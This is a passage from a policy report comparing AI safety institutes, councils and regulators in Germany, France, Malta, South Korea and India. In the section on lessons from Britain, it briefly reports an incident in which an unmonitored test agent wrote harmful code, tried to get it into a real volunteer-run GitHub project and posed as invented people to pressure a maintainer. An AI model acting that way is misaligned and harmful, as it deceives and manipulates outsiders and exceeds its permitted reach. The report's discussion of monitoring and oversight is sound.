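Pralle and colleagues propose turning the institute into a GmbH, a limited liability company, with the federal government as its only owner. Their model is SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation. A 2023 law lets SPRIND decide when there are compelling reasons to pay above the usual rates. SPRIND can also carry over 30 per cent of its annual federal funding into later years. With the same flexibility, a testing institute could start an urgent project in December without waiting for the next budget.

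Parliament would have to grant these freedoms, as it did for SPRIND, because the legal form alone would not provide them. Nor would a GmbH make the institute independent of ministers, since the government, as owner, would appoint the director and could issue instructions. If the institute is to publish findings that embarrass a minister, the law or the company's articles would have to protect its right to do so.

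Most German funding proposals range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, similar to the £66 million that Pralle and colleagues give for the British institute. In July the German government told parliament that it could not yet give details of the long-term legal structure.

#### Berlin, for now

Several cities competed for the institute. Saarland, which hosts DFKI's computer scientists and a large cybersecurity research centre in Saarbrücken, offered financial help and was open to paying the rent for a time. Bavaria campaigned for Munich, and members of the Bundestag spoke up for Dresden and Darmstadt.

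The government chose Berlin for the first phase, reportedly to keep the institute close to the ministries. That makes sense because the institute will have to brief officials at short notice, sometimes on classified matters. But the location for the second phase is undecided, and Saarland plans to try again to host the institute. Until the government decides, a specialist in Saarbrücken or Munich can't know whether accepting a job would eventually mean moving.

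### The German regulator and its exceptions

BNetzA became Germany's main AI regulator on 29 July 2026, shortly before the institute's launch. It also regulates telecommunications, energy, post and rail networks. Bundesnetzagentur (2026) describes the German approach as a hybrid, in which established regulators continue to oversee their own sectors. For example, the financial supervisor BaFin checks AI systems that banks use for regulated financial business, and the states' media authorities check AI in the media.

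BNetzA handles most other systems under national supervision and receives complaints about all of them. Its coordination centre gives other regulators technical help on request and works towards a consistent interpretation of the law. The centre can also set up a committee of federal and state authorities. Unlike DE-AISI, it has a statutory task of coordinating other agencies, though it cannot overrule them.

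The implementing law, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), contains an unusual exception for the tax administration. If BNetzA suspects that a federal tax authority's AI system breaks the law, it needs the finance ministry's agreement before it can take enforcement action. If the two don't agree by a deadline, the case passes to the ministry, so the ministry responsible for the tax authorities can take over a case against one of them by withholding its agreement.

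The law is stricter about AI systems used in policing, migration and justice. A chamber inside BNetzA supervises them and may not take instructions from anyone. Its three members are the agency's president and vice-presidents, who must act independently in the chamber while also running an ordinary federal agency. They report to the Bundestag once a year. Each state still chooses the regulators for AI systems used by its own authorities, including its police.

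The states' data protection authorities had wanted this work. In September 2025 they accused the digital ministry of weakening fundamental rights and argued that the AI Act had already assigned the task to them (Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörden der Länder, *Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden*, 2025). Their legal argument is weaker than it sounds, because the Act allows a country to choose another body with the same independence. But a chamber made up of BNetzA's own leadership may not meet that condition.

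According to the Weizenbaum-Institut in Berlin, the ministry's reasons were that it wanted to avoid splitting responsibilities and that data protection authorities lack experience with product regulation. The second reason is reasonable for a toy or a lift, but less convincing for a system that helps police identify suspects, where the main questions are about personal data and people's rights.

### What DE-AISI can share with its neighbours

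DE-AISI has no regulatory tasks, but it started with help from two agencies that do. BNetzA enforces the AI Act, and the BSI has enforcement powers over information security. Developers may suspect that a weakness they reveal to the institute in confidence will soon reach a regulator.

Pralle and colleagues take this worry seriously. BNetzA can't punish a model developer itself, but it can ask the Commission to use its powers if BNetzA's own work requires it. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute give BNetzA and the BSI only general findings about frontier AI, without confidential details about individual developers.

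This might win the institute better access, but would make it less useful to the people who have to act. A regulator can do little if it is told only that "some models" help attackers break into hospital computer systems. It needs to know which model, how the testers got it to help, and whether the developer has fixed the problem. A better rule might keep ordinary results confidential and list in advance the few dangers the institute must report. Developers would then know the terms before they shared a model.

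It will be hard to keep the BSI separate from the regulator. In a statement to the Bundestag, BSI (2026) welcomed the close connection between its own technical expertise and BNetzA's market surveillance. The BSI is therefore supposed to help both the regulator and an institute that promises not to regulate. Separate teams, with written rules on what they may tell each other, would make the institute's promise easier to believe.

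Bitkom wants the digital ministry to lead, with the chancellery and the interior and defence ministries also involved. This structure could spare the institute some of the delays that Japan's institute reports. Bitkom also warns against duplicating the work of the BSI and BNetzA, which is a risk while the institute depends on both agencies.

The data protection authorities have no published role in the institute. The federal commissioner, BfDI (2026), discussed how market surveillance and data protection fit together in a statement to the Bundestag, but the law that followed does not cover the institute. The right to request documents under the AI Act does not cover it either, because that right applies to market surveillance authorities. If the institute found that a model reveals personal data from its training, it would need a separate agreement to tell a data protection authority.

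### Lessons from Britain and the United States

Wählisch draws several lessons for Germany from institutes abroad, one of which concerns the testers' own mistakes. In the most serious of the British incidents of July 2026, an agent wrote harmful code and tried to get it accepted into software that volunteers really maintain on GitHub. To put pressure on one of the maintainers, it posed as several invented people. The testers had given the agent internet access and were not actively monitoring it.

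The British institute discovered the behaviour itself and published an account, and Wählisch credits it for that. But Wählisch wants the German institute to monitor its agents continuously, limit what they can reach, and have serious incidents reviewed independently. An institute whose own tests endanger outsiders is in a weak position to criticise a company's security.

He also worries about the institute's dependence on companies. If it criticises a developer too harshly, it may lose access to the next model. The developer can also advertise the government's test without publishing the findings. A standard sentence in every access agreement could allow the institute to correct a company that misrepresents its results, even if the results stay confidential.

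The third lesson is that a new administration can easily redirect such a body, as the American institute's change of name and mission in 2025 showed. Wählisch recommends stable funding, open research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings. The German plans do not yet guarantee any of these.

Wählisch's most important question is what happens after the institute finds a serious danger: which authority can demand a correction, when the BSI, BNetzA or the AI Office must become involved, and when the public should know. Pralle and colleagues want a barrier between the institute and the regulators, while Wählisch wants a formal route from one to the other. Both are possible if the institute can normally keep a developer's secrets but must break confidentiality in defined emergencies. The government would have to write that rule before the first emergency, because developers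 will not trust a rule introduced during a test.

### France: four existing bodies and two steering offices

France avoided many of the questions facing Germany by not creating a new organisation. In January 2025, shortly before the Paris AI summit, the government grouped four public bodies under the name INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI. INESIA has no legal personality, and its members keep their own staff and budgets.

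The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which coordinates defence and security policy across ministries, steers INESIA on behalf of the prime minister. The Directorate General for Enterprise, which promotes French industry, steers it jointly on behalf of the economy ministry. INESIA therefore has a short route to the prime minister, but one of the offices steering it also has an interest in the success of French AI companies.

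The four members do quite different things:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, protects government networks and critical infrastructure. It is part of the SGDSN.
- Inria is the national research institute for computer science.
- LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory, tests and certifies products, including AI systems.
- PEReN is a team of data scientists that helps public authorities to examine digital platforms and algorithms.

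Together, INESIA's members cover most of what an AI safety institute needs, from basic research to repeatable tests. The arrangement was quick to set up, and France did not have to find a building or create a new pay scale. Its weakness is that each member has other responsibilities. If ANSSI has to deal with a large cyberattack, its specialists may have little time for an INESIA project, and the steering offices would have to decide which comes first.

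INESIA was founded to analyse risks to national security, support the regulation of AI, and assess the performance and reliability of models. Its task of supporting regulation sets it apart from the German institute, though INESIA has no regulatory powers itself.

INESIA's best-known work so far is international. France took part in joint tests by the network of institutes, including one that compared how models behave in ten languages. A safeguard that works in English may fail in French or Swahili, and an institute with native speakers can notice this more easily. INESIA also wrote the network's paper on deciding the purpose of a test in advance. It has published much less about individual frontier models than the British institute has.

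### Data regulators in France and Malta

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, is not a member of INESIA. It enforces data protection law, and in 2022 it fined the American company Clearview AI €20 million for collecting people's photographs from the internet without a legal basis, for use in face recognition.

INESIA takes direction from the prime minister's security staff and the economy ministry, while the CNIL must not take instructions from the government. This is a good reason to keep the CNIL outside INESIA, since membership could raise doubts about its independence, especially in cases that involve the security services or a French AI company.

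The CNIL still works with most of INESIA's members. In June 2025 it started the PANAME project with ANSSI, PEReN and a research programme that Inria leads. The partners are developing software to test whether an AI model has memorised personal data. An investigator could use it to find out whether a chatbot that repeats someone's diagnosis learned it during training.

The CNIL also has a larger role in France's plan for the AI Act than its German counterparts have in Germany's. In September 2025 the government proposed dividing market surveillance among many existing regulators. The consumer protection authority would coordinate them, and the CNIL would supervise many AI systems used in biometrics, policing, migration and employment. ANSSI and PEReN, two of INESIA's four members, would give the regulators technical support directly, without a separate agreement between INESIA and the CNIL.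 The plan needed Parliament's approval.

Malta connects a council with its data regulator more formally. The AI Governance Council, which the head of the civil service set up in July 2026, oversees AI in public administration under the Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer. The Office of the Prime Minister describes it as the central point of coordination with the data protection commissioner and the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, which both keep their statutory powers. The council runs a register of the government's AI systems, sets standards for buying and using them, and decides which ministries' projects come first, but it does not test frontier models. If the council planned a system to match patients' records across hospitals, the commissioner could raise a legal problem before the government bought anything.

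### A dangerous finding on its way from Berlin to Brussels

Suppose the German institute tests a new general-purpose model that is already on the market and finds that it can plan and carry out an intrusion into a hospital network. The institute would first tell the developer, which may fix the problem voluntarily. It would also inform the responsible ministries, which could take the matter to the National Security Council.

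The BSI can tell the hospitals which weaknesses to repair and can warn the public about an unsafe product, as it did with Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2022. But it has no power under the AI Act to take the model off the market.

BNetzA doesn't either, although it is the national AI regulator. It can involve the European Commission in two ways. It can ask the Commission to use its powers over models, provided this helps BNetzA with its own tasks. If the developer also offers its own chatbot based on the model, BNetzA can send the AI Office a formal request about the chatbot. BNetzA must then name the provider, describe the facts, and explain which rule the provider may have broken. The institute's report would supply most of those facts if the institute were free to share it.

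A third route is through the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The panel can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The institute could also call the AI Office, which it was already in contact with in August. The institute is not obliged to report anything through any of these routes.

Once the AI Office knows about the danger, it can demand documents and test the model itself, using the deep access the law provides. If the tests raise serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. It can fine a developer that ignores such a request up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

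Under its rules of July 2026, the European Commission can also order interim measures in an emergency, before it opens formal proceedings. These may include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs evidence of an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the AI Act.

The second condition could be harder to meet. Developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the Commission would have to show that this developer had probably failed to do so, not merely that its model could attack a network. A company that had found the same weakness, documented it and installed reasonable safeguards would have a good defence, even if the institute's testers got past them.

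If INESIA had made the discovery, the SGDSN could have told the prime minister at once, and ANSSI could have helped French hospitals. An order under the AI Act to withdraw the model would still have had to come from Brussels. Even that order would have had limited effect on a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall existing copies.

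## South Korea: an AI law that provides for a council and an institute

South Korea's parliament provided for both an AI council and an AI safety institute in one law, usually called the AI Basic Act. The law passed on 26 December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. The British, German and French institutes are based on government decisions rather than statutes, and Japan's AI Promotion Act created a council of ministers but no institute.

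Both bodies are older than the Act. The president's AI committee dates from September 2024, and the institute opened two months later. Choi, in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, describes a simple division of work in which the science ministry carries out policy, the committee deliberates and decides, and the institute provides support. The details of the law make this division less clear.

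### What the law requires and what it permits

| Body | The Act requires | The Act permits | Decrees add |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's committee (Articles 7 and 8) | A committee that the president chairs, with most members from outside government | Recommendations to public bodies and AI companies | More members and vice-chairs, and the task of checking ministries' progress |
| AI Safety Institute (Article 12) | Nothing until the minister decides to run one | The science minister to operate an institute, and the government to help pay for it | A threshold for the models whose developers the institute helps |
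| Ministry of Science and ICT (Articles 6, 32 and 40) | A national AI plan every three years, and detailed safety rules for the most powerful models | Investigations, and orders to correct or suspend a service | Which models and foreign companies the rules cover |

Under Article 12, the minister "may" operate an institute, whose work includes analysing risks, researching evaluation methods and helping developers meet the Act's safety rules. The article does not require the minister to operate one, and it sets no budget. A minister could therefore close the institute without needing parliament to repeal anything.

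The ministry's own powers are firmer. Under Article 32, developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the minister. The ministry can order a company that breaks the Act to correct the problem or suspend the service. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists disobeying such an order and refusing an inspection among the grounds for a fine. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000.

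The enforcement decree of January 2026 narrows Article 32 to systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, use state-of-the-art technology, and pose risks that could widely affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, found that no Korean model had reached the computing threshold and that only a few American ones probably had. Park, a law professor who also works on the president's committee, wants the threshold reconsidered. It counts only the computing used in training, but newer models get much of their ability from the computing they do while answering a question.

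Other rules apply to "high-impact" AI, which is used in fields such as hiring, lending, medical devices and nuclear safety. The decree tries to keep these rules from duplicating other regulations. For example, the maker of a self-driving car can skip some or all of the high-impact duties if the car meets the transport rules.

For at least the first year, the ministry will not impose fines and will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. If the institute found that a chatbot could help someone break into hospital networks, the ministry might well decide not to investigate because no such harm had occurred yet.

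### The president's committee

The National AI Strategy Committee combines the two sorts of council, since both ministers and outside experts sit on it. The president chairs it, and outsiders have the majority. A decree of September 2025 raised the maximum membership from 45 to 50 and the number of vice-chairs from one to three. One of the vice-chairs is a full-time post for someone from outside government. The decree also added the ministers for defence, health, the environment, labour and small business, according to the law firm Shin & Kim.

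The same decree created a council of chief AI officers, made up of vice-ministers and deputy mayors. It may be the more useful body for everyday coordination, since vice-ministers can reassign staff in their own ministries.

The committee takes formal decisions on plans that ministries bring to it. In February 2025, for instance, the science minister asked it to decide on a proposal to buy more computing capacity and train specialists. It can also make recommendations to ministries. If it recommends changing a law or a system, the head of the public body concerned must draw up a plan to do so. The committee cannot amend the law itself or punish a minister who produces a weak plan.

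The committee's AI Action Plan of February 2026, which is also the three-year plan that the Act requires, contains 326 "policy recommendations" but describes them as tasks the ministries must carry out. Most have a deadline, and a quarter were due by the end of March, about a month after the committee finished the plan. The science ministry received 121, the education ministry 32 and the National Intelligence Service ten. The committee kept nine for itself.

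Because the president chairs the committee, its recommendations can be hard to refuse. He can also give it urgent work outside its usual subjects. In September 2025 a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon shut down all 709 government systems housed there. Two days after the fire began, the president told the committee to redesign how the state manages its information systems. Full recovery took 95 days, according to the committee's paper on government infrastructure.

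The AI Basic Act has been the best test of the committee's authority. The committee's members considered the Act's regulatory provisions unclear and hard to enforce, and discussed postponing them. But the science ministry had already denied that it would delay the Act, and any delay needed parliament's agreement. So the committee settled for what it called a second-best approach and told the ministry, in item 34 of the Action Plan, to revise the rules after they took effect.

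Park writes that the committee "mandated" these amendments. He is not a neutral source, because he helped to shape the proposals behind item 34, but the ministry has since partly accepted the argument. MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes* reports that the ministry has begun an early review of the Act with industry, academics and civil society. The committee could put the problem on the ministry's agenda, but only parliament can change the statute.

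*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a paper from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that the committee already has too much power over regulation. ITIF would let the committee set strategy and allocate resources but leave the rules for medical or financial AI to the ministries that know those fields. This would protect expertise, but the committee could no longer press a ministry to change a rule that conflicts with another ministry's, and no other body can do so.

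### An institute inside a research laboratory

The institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, as a follow-up to the Seoul summit that May (The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024)). Its host is the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large public laboratory that the science ministry oversees through a research council. ETRI lists the institute among its units, and people apply for jobs there through ETRI's recruitment website.

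Korea's institute therefore has a simpler structure than Japan's. One ministry sets its direction and one laboratory employs its staff, with no committee of twelve ministries in between. The drawback is that other ministries have less reason to pay attention to it.

The institute has three divisions, for policy, evaluation and technology. It was to start with ten people from ETRI and some staff on loan from elsewhere, and to add about twenty more after 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. That would make it about as large as Japan's institute and far smaller than Britain's. The Act doesn't guarantee the institute a set amount of money, so its budget depends on the government's annual decisions and on ETRI.

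Its first director, Kim Myuhng-joo, took office with a consortium of 24 companies, universities and research bodies. He planned to begin with deepfake evaluations, for which the government had already set aside money (Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director*). Deepfakes were an urgent subject in South Korea after a scandal that year over fake sexual images of real people, many of them minors, on Telegram.

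The institute has since worked on an AI Risk Map, a systematic overview of AI's dangers. An American partner, the Institute for Security and Technology, joined the discussions in July 2025. When a Korean delegation visited Washington that November, the Korean institute proposed that the two institutes map AI risks to national security together, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and the Korea Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Join Forces* describes. The Korean institute also took part in the international network's tests of models in ten languages, including Korean.

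The safety institute's most direct contribution to the law is the guideline on Article 32, which explains how developers of the most powerful models should manage risks. It affects fewer companies than the guidelines on other parts of the Act, which the ministry assigned to other agencies. The National Information Society Agency explained what counts as high-impact AI, a telecommunications standards body covered labelling and companies' duties, and a policy research institute dealt with impact assessments.

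The institute has no power to demand a model from a developer. Developers report to the minister, who can ask the institute to help interpret the report. The institute's mission also includes helping Korean AI companies become more competitive and expand abroad, according to Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI*.

### The regulator for personal data

The Personal Information Protection Commission is South Korea's data protection authority. It has been a central government agency since 2020 and can investigate, give orders and impose fines. In 2025 the maximum fine for a serious breach was 3 per cent of turnover. That August the commission fined the mobile operator SK Telecom about 134.8 billion won after hackers stole its customers' data. This was roughly 4,500 times the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act.

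The commission also advises companies before problems occur. In 2024 it explained when a developer may train a model on personal data from public websites, and published a method for assessing AI's risks to privacy. In August 2025 it issued guidance for generative AI that covers each stage, from choosing a system's purpose and legal basis to training it and monitoring it in use.

The data protection law can also help people whom the AI Basic Act leaves out. In Park's example, one firm develops hiring software and another sells it to an employer. Under the science ministry's reading of the Act, the "user" they must protect is the employer, so the job applicant has no such protection. Park traces this partly to the ministry's past as a telecommunications regulator, when its task was to protect a network's customers.

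But if the software rejects the applicant without any human involvement, Article 37-2 of the data protection law may give the applicant a right to an explanation or to refuse the decision. The commission enforces that right. It will be harder to use if a manager has also looked at the application, even briefly.

### The DeepSeek app

The commission's best-known AI case concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its chatbot app in South Korea in January 2025. On 31 January the commission asked the company what personal data it collected and where the data went. Two weeks later, DeepSeek admitted that it had not taken enough account of Korean law. On the commission's recommendation, it stopped new downloads from Korean app stores on 15 February. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open.

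The commission announced on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without getting their consent or mentioning the transfers in its privacy policy. The data included what people typed into the chatbot, which went to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used Volcano Engine's services to improve the app's security and design. It had stopped sending the text on 10 April.

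The commission also found that users had no way to keep their text out of the training data, and that the app did not check whether users were under 14. DeepSeek fixed both problems during the investigation.

The commission recommended that DeepSeek have the text at Volcano Engine destroyed, find a proper legal basis for sending data abroad, and publish its privacy policy in Korean. Korean law treats a company that accepts such a recommendation as if it had received an order, and the company must report what it has done. Downloads resumed on 28 April, a little over ten weeks after they had stopped.

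The commission changed a foreign company's behaviour in three months without imposing a fine. DeepSeek had good reason to cooperate, because the commission could have opened a formal case and ordered it to stop processing Koreans' data. The safety institute could have examined the app's network traffic and perhaps found the same transfers, but DeepSeek would have had no duty to answer the institute's questions.

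The commission's case, however, was about data and left most of the model's behaviour unexamined. It did not establish whether the model would help with a cyberattack or how well it resisted agent hijacking, which the American centre has since tested in Chinese models. DeepSeek also lets anyone download its model, so a Korean company could have run a copy on its own servers throughout those ten weeks without sending any data to China. The commission would have had little reason to object, although the copy would have had the same weaknesses as the original.

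The institute could also have helped with the commission's questions. Deleting the text at Volcano Engine removes only that copy. If DeepSeek had already trained a model on what Korean users typed, the institute's testers could have checked whether the model had memorised any of it. But in February 2025 the institute was less than three months old and had only its founding staff. A set procedure for requesting its testers' help would make such help more likely next time.

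### What the statute has changed

Being named in the AI Basic Act has given the institute some security. Parliament has publicly described the institute's work, so a minister who closed it would have to explain who would do that work instead. The minister also cannot change the institute's tasks through a press statement, as the American commerce secretary did.

Article 11 of the Act provides for another research body, an AI Policy Center, to help the ministry develop policy. The analyst Seungmin Helen Lee reports in *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) that nobody had set up the centre by July 2026, half a year after the Act took effect. The safety institute, by contrast, existed before the Act provided for it.

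The president renamed and enlarged the committee by decree in September 2025, while the Act still used the old name. Parliament amended the Act at the end of December to match his changes, and also gave the committee a stronger legal role (DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*).

There is less evidence that the law has made the institute more influential. The British institute tests leading models before release without any statute, while the Korean institute has a legal role in a safety regime that so far covers a handful of foreign models and carries no fines. Helen Lee thinks the maximum fine is too low to matter to most medium-sized or large companies, even after the first year. She recommends phasing in higher penalties.

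ITIF proposes amending Article 12 so that the institute also studies AI systems after their release. This could suit a small institute, because it could test a public chatbot without waiting for the developer's permission. The institute would still need the ministry or another regulator to act on the results.

### Too many bodies with similar tasks

In the Action Plan, the committee gives the National Intelligence Service some work that resembles a safety institute's. By mid-2027, the service is to work with the science ministry, the data protection commission and private hackers to set up a system for attacking the public sector's AI tools to find weaknesses in safety and privacy. It is also to prepare for AI that helps people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The recommendations name several partners for these tasks, but not the safety institute.

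One reason to involve an intelligence service is that it can handle secret information that a laboratory in Pangyo cannot. The plan limits the service's role in the private sector to helping ministries that request it, and requires the usual reports to parliament on its AI work. But a developer could end up answering similar questions from both the service and the institute.

The plan also calls for a national "superintelligence" laboratory by the end of 2026 to develop the most advanced AI. The science ministry is to provide it with top researchers, money and guaranteed independence, none of which Article 12 promises the safety institute. Parliament's December amendments gave such research institutes a separate legal basis, but the laboratory and the safety institute will compete for some of the same specialists.

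Regulators' responsibilities also overlap. Park points out that the media and communications commission issued its own guideline in January 2026, which treats AI services broadly as subject to telecommunications law. A company that offers a chatbot may therefore have to satisfy that commission, the science ministry and the data protection commission. The committee complains that ministries are separately preparing AI bills that could contradict the Basic Act.

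It is equally critical of how the state manages data. Several laws govern public and private data, and four committees supervise policy or settle disputes. Public bodies also have separate officers for providing data and for using it in administration. In February 2026 the government made the head of its national data agency, formerly the statistics office, chief data officer for the whole state. That agency could become a central data authority, separate from the commission that protects personal data.

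The committee gave itself until the end of June to work out how this officer should divide the work with the chief AI officer and a new chief technology officer. The ministries then had until the end of the year to send parliament the necessary bills. In September the committee's full-time vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, promised a shift from writing strategies to carrying them out (Financial News' *AI policy shifts from strategy to execution* (2026)).

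## India: a governance group, an expert committee and an institute

India has an AI council, an expert committee and an AI safety institute, but unlike South Korea, it has no AI law that gives them a legal basis. The design comes from *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). A committee chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, drafted the guidelines for the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which published them in November 2025. When MeitY created the council and the expert committee five months later, it put its own minister in charge of the council and left out all the regulators that the drafters had wanted as members.

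### The design of November 2025

The India AI Governance Guidelines recommended regulating the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. According to the guidelines, existing laws on information technology, personal data, consumer protection and crime could deal with many of the risks, so India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage". But India had no single regulator for new technologies, and the guidelines called for a way to coordinate the existing ones.

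They proposed an AI Governance Group, a small permanent body chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser, the government's chief scientist. Its members would come from five ministries and departments, the policy think tank NITI Aayog, and many regulators. The regulators included the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the securities regulator SEBI, the Competition Commission and the Data Protection Board. The group would coordinate policy, look for gaps in the law and issue guidelines on how to hold companies to existing rules.

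A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would brief the group on new capabilities, risks and foreign policy. Its members would include specialists in machine learning, law, public administration and national security.

The AI safety institute would do the technical work. Its tasks would include testing systems, drafting standards and explaining to companies how existing laws apply to AI. It would also send risk assessments to the governance group and the expert committee, and represent India in the international network of institutes. India was not among the ten members that the British government listed a month later.

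If the institute discovered that cheap voice-cloning software could fool the telephone checks that banks use, it would report this to the expert committee and the group. The committee would advise whether the rules for banks had a gap, and the group would agree on a response. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) would then order banks to change their checks. The RBI's seat in the group matters because only its order would be binding.

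### What the ministry created

In mid-February 2026, just before an international AI summit in New Delhi, the group and the committee were still only proposals, according to the Press Information Bureau's government backgrounder *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026). MeitY set up both on 13 April with two short office memoranda, *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026) and *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026).

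| | Plan of November 2025 | Memoranda of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair of the group | Principal Scientific Adviser | Minister of electronics and IT |
| Ministries and departments in the group | Electronics and IT, home affairs, external affairs, science, telecommunications | Electronics and IT, economic affairs, science, telecommunications |
| Other members | NITI Aayog, the scientific adviser's office | NITI Aayog, the scientific adviser, the chief economic adviser, the National Security Council Secretariat |
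| Regulators in the group | Banking, securities, telecommunications, competition, data protection and others | None |
| Expert committee | Specialists in technology, law, public administration and national security | MeitY's most senior official, two computer scientists, three industry associations |

IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column for privacy professionals, calls the group India's first formal top-level body for coordinating AI policy across ministries. Its chair, Ashwini Vaishnaw, heads MeitY and the ministries of railways and of information and broadcasting. He can carry out a decision in those ministries immediately, which a scientific adviser could not. But he may have to settle disputes involving MeitY, a conflict of interest the adviser would not have had because he ran no ministry. Vaishnaw has no authority over the home ministry, which deals with the police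 and has no seat in the group.

The word "Economic" in the group's name refers to its additional tasks, which are to plan ten years of AI deployment, study which jobs are at risk, and sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". A use could be deferred because the data is poor or because too many displaced workers would be unable to find other work. These tasks are sensible for a country with a large informal workforce, but they leave the group's ten busy members less time for safety.

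The expert committee is narrower than the drafters proposed. Three of its six members represent industry: NASSCOM for software companies, MAIT for hardware manufacturers, and the Data Security Council of India, which NASSCOM founded. No member represents consumers or civil society, and the memorandum reserves no seat for a lawyer. MeitY's secretary, the ministry's top civil servant, chairs the committee and convenes the group it advises. Advice can therefore reach the group quickly, but an expert who thinks MeitY is making a mistake has to persuade MeitY's secretary to pass that on.

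Both bodies depend on the minister's approval, so a later minister could change or dissolve them with another memorandum. The two documents give them no budget or staff of their own and set no rules for voting, meeting frequency or publication. MeitY does not appear to have released minutes or decisions from either body, so outsiders cannot tell how active they are.

Officials had high expectations at the start. Aryan (2026), in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, reported that the group would probably push for a single legal framework covering all AI companies operating in India. It was also expected to concentrate funding on a few uses in healthcare, farming and education that could show results within 12 to 18 months. But when Vaishnaw announced a consultation on regulation that October, he said he would ask his department to write the paper and did not present it as the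 group's work.

### An institute spread across universities

India's government had reasons to avoid an institute that looked like a regulator. In March 2024 MeitY told companies to get government permission before releasing AI models that were unreliable or not fully tested. It dropped the demand two weeks later after protests from start-ups and investors. In a Carnegie Endowment (2024) publication that September, one contributor described industry's fear that a safety institute would become "another bureaucratic address".

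Vaishnaw announced the institute in January 2025 as a hub-and-spoke research network. The hub is part of the IndiaAI Mission, MeitY's programme to provide computing power, data, training and funding for AI. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the mission would "incubate" the institute, while universities and companies joined as partners and took on projects. The mission that hosts the institute also subsidises Indian AI developers. Two officials who ran the mission, Abhishek Singh and Kavita Bhatia, also sat on the committee that recommended more resources for the institute.

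In 2025 MeitY invited universities, start-ups, established companies, legal bodies and government agencies to apply by 9 June to become partners, the "spokes" around the institute's hub. Each partner would set up its own "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell" to do its assigned work, according to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants. The partners would employ the researchers, so the hub could remain small.

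IndiaAI chooses research projects through open calls on set themes. The first round, in 2024, produced eight projects. IIT Jodhpur, for example, worked on machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model, and the National Institute of Technology in Raipur worked on reducing bias. A second call drew more than 400 proposals, and IndiaAI chose five. Three concern deepfakes:

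- IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras are building a detection system in which several AI agents check a piece of media.
- IIT Mandi is working with the forensic service of the state of Himachal Pradesh on fake video and forged signatures.
- IIT Kharagpur is developing a detector for cloned voices that works during a call.

The other two deal with gender bias in language models for farming and with tools for testing the security of AI systems.

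This arrangement suits a country with many languages and strong technical universities. A team that works with farmers may notice that a model gives women worse advice, which a laboratory testing in English would probably miss. A forensic service that uses the researchers' detector can also tell them whether it is good enough for real cases.

It is less suitable for testing frontier models. If a developer offers two weeks of access before a release, a call for proposals is too slow. The developer would also want to know how many cells could see the model and who was responsible for keeping it secret. Japan's institute has trouble sharing information among its partners, and India's partners include private companies that may compete with the developer. A small permanent testing team at the hub would solve much of this problem. The guidelines recommend a dedicated secretariat, but for research,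 drafting and training rather than testing.

Funding also limits the institute. When the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, it set aside about 103.7 billion rupees over five years. The "Safe and Trusted AI" part, which includes the institute, was to receive about 205 million rupees, or 0.2 per cent. That was roughly $2.5 million, far less than the British institute spends in one year. Later budgets may have been larger, but the institute's public record still consists mainly of research projects and tools. In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described tools and frameworks that were still in development.

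### The Data Protection Board and the financial regulators

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 provides for a Data Protection Board that can investigate breaches and impose fines of up to 2.5 billion rupees, or close to $30 million. If a company has been fined at least twice, the Board can advise the government to block its service.

The Board is a weaker authority than its counterparts in Japan, South Korea or France. It decides cases, but MeitY writes the rules, and the government can exempt state agencies from much of the law. The government also chooses the Board's members, who serve renewable terms of only two years. A member who hopes for another term may hesitate to rule against a project the government cares about.

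The Board's enforcement powers were also delayed. The government brought the Act into force in stages from November 2025, about a week after the guidelines came out. The sections establishing the Board took effect immediately, but companies' main duties and the Board's power to fine them were due to take effect eighteen months later, in May 2027. Under that timetable, the Board could not act in 2026 against a company that trained a chatbot on leaked medical records.

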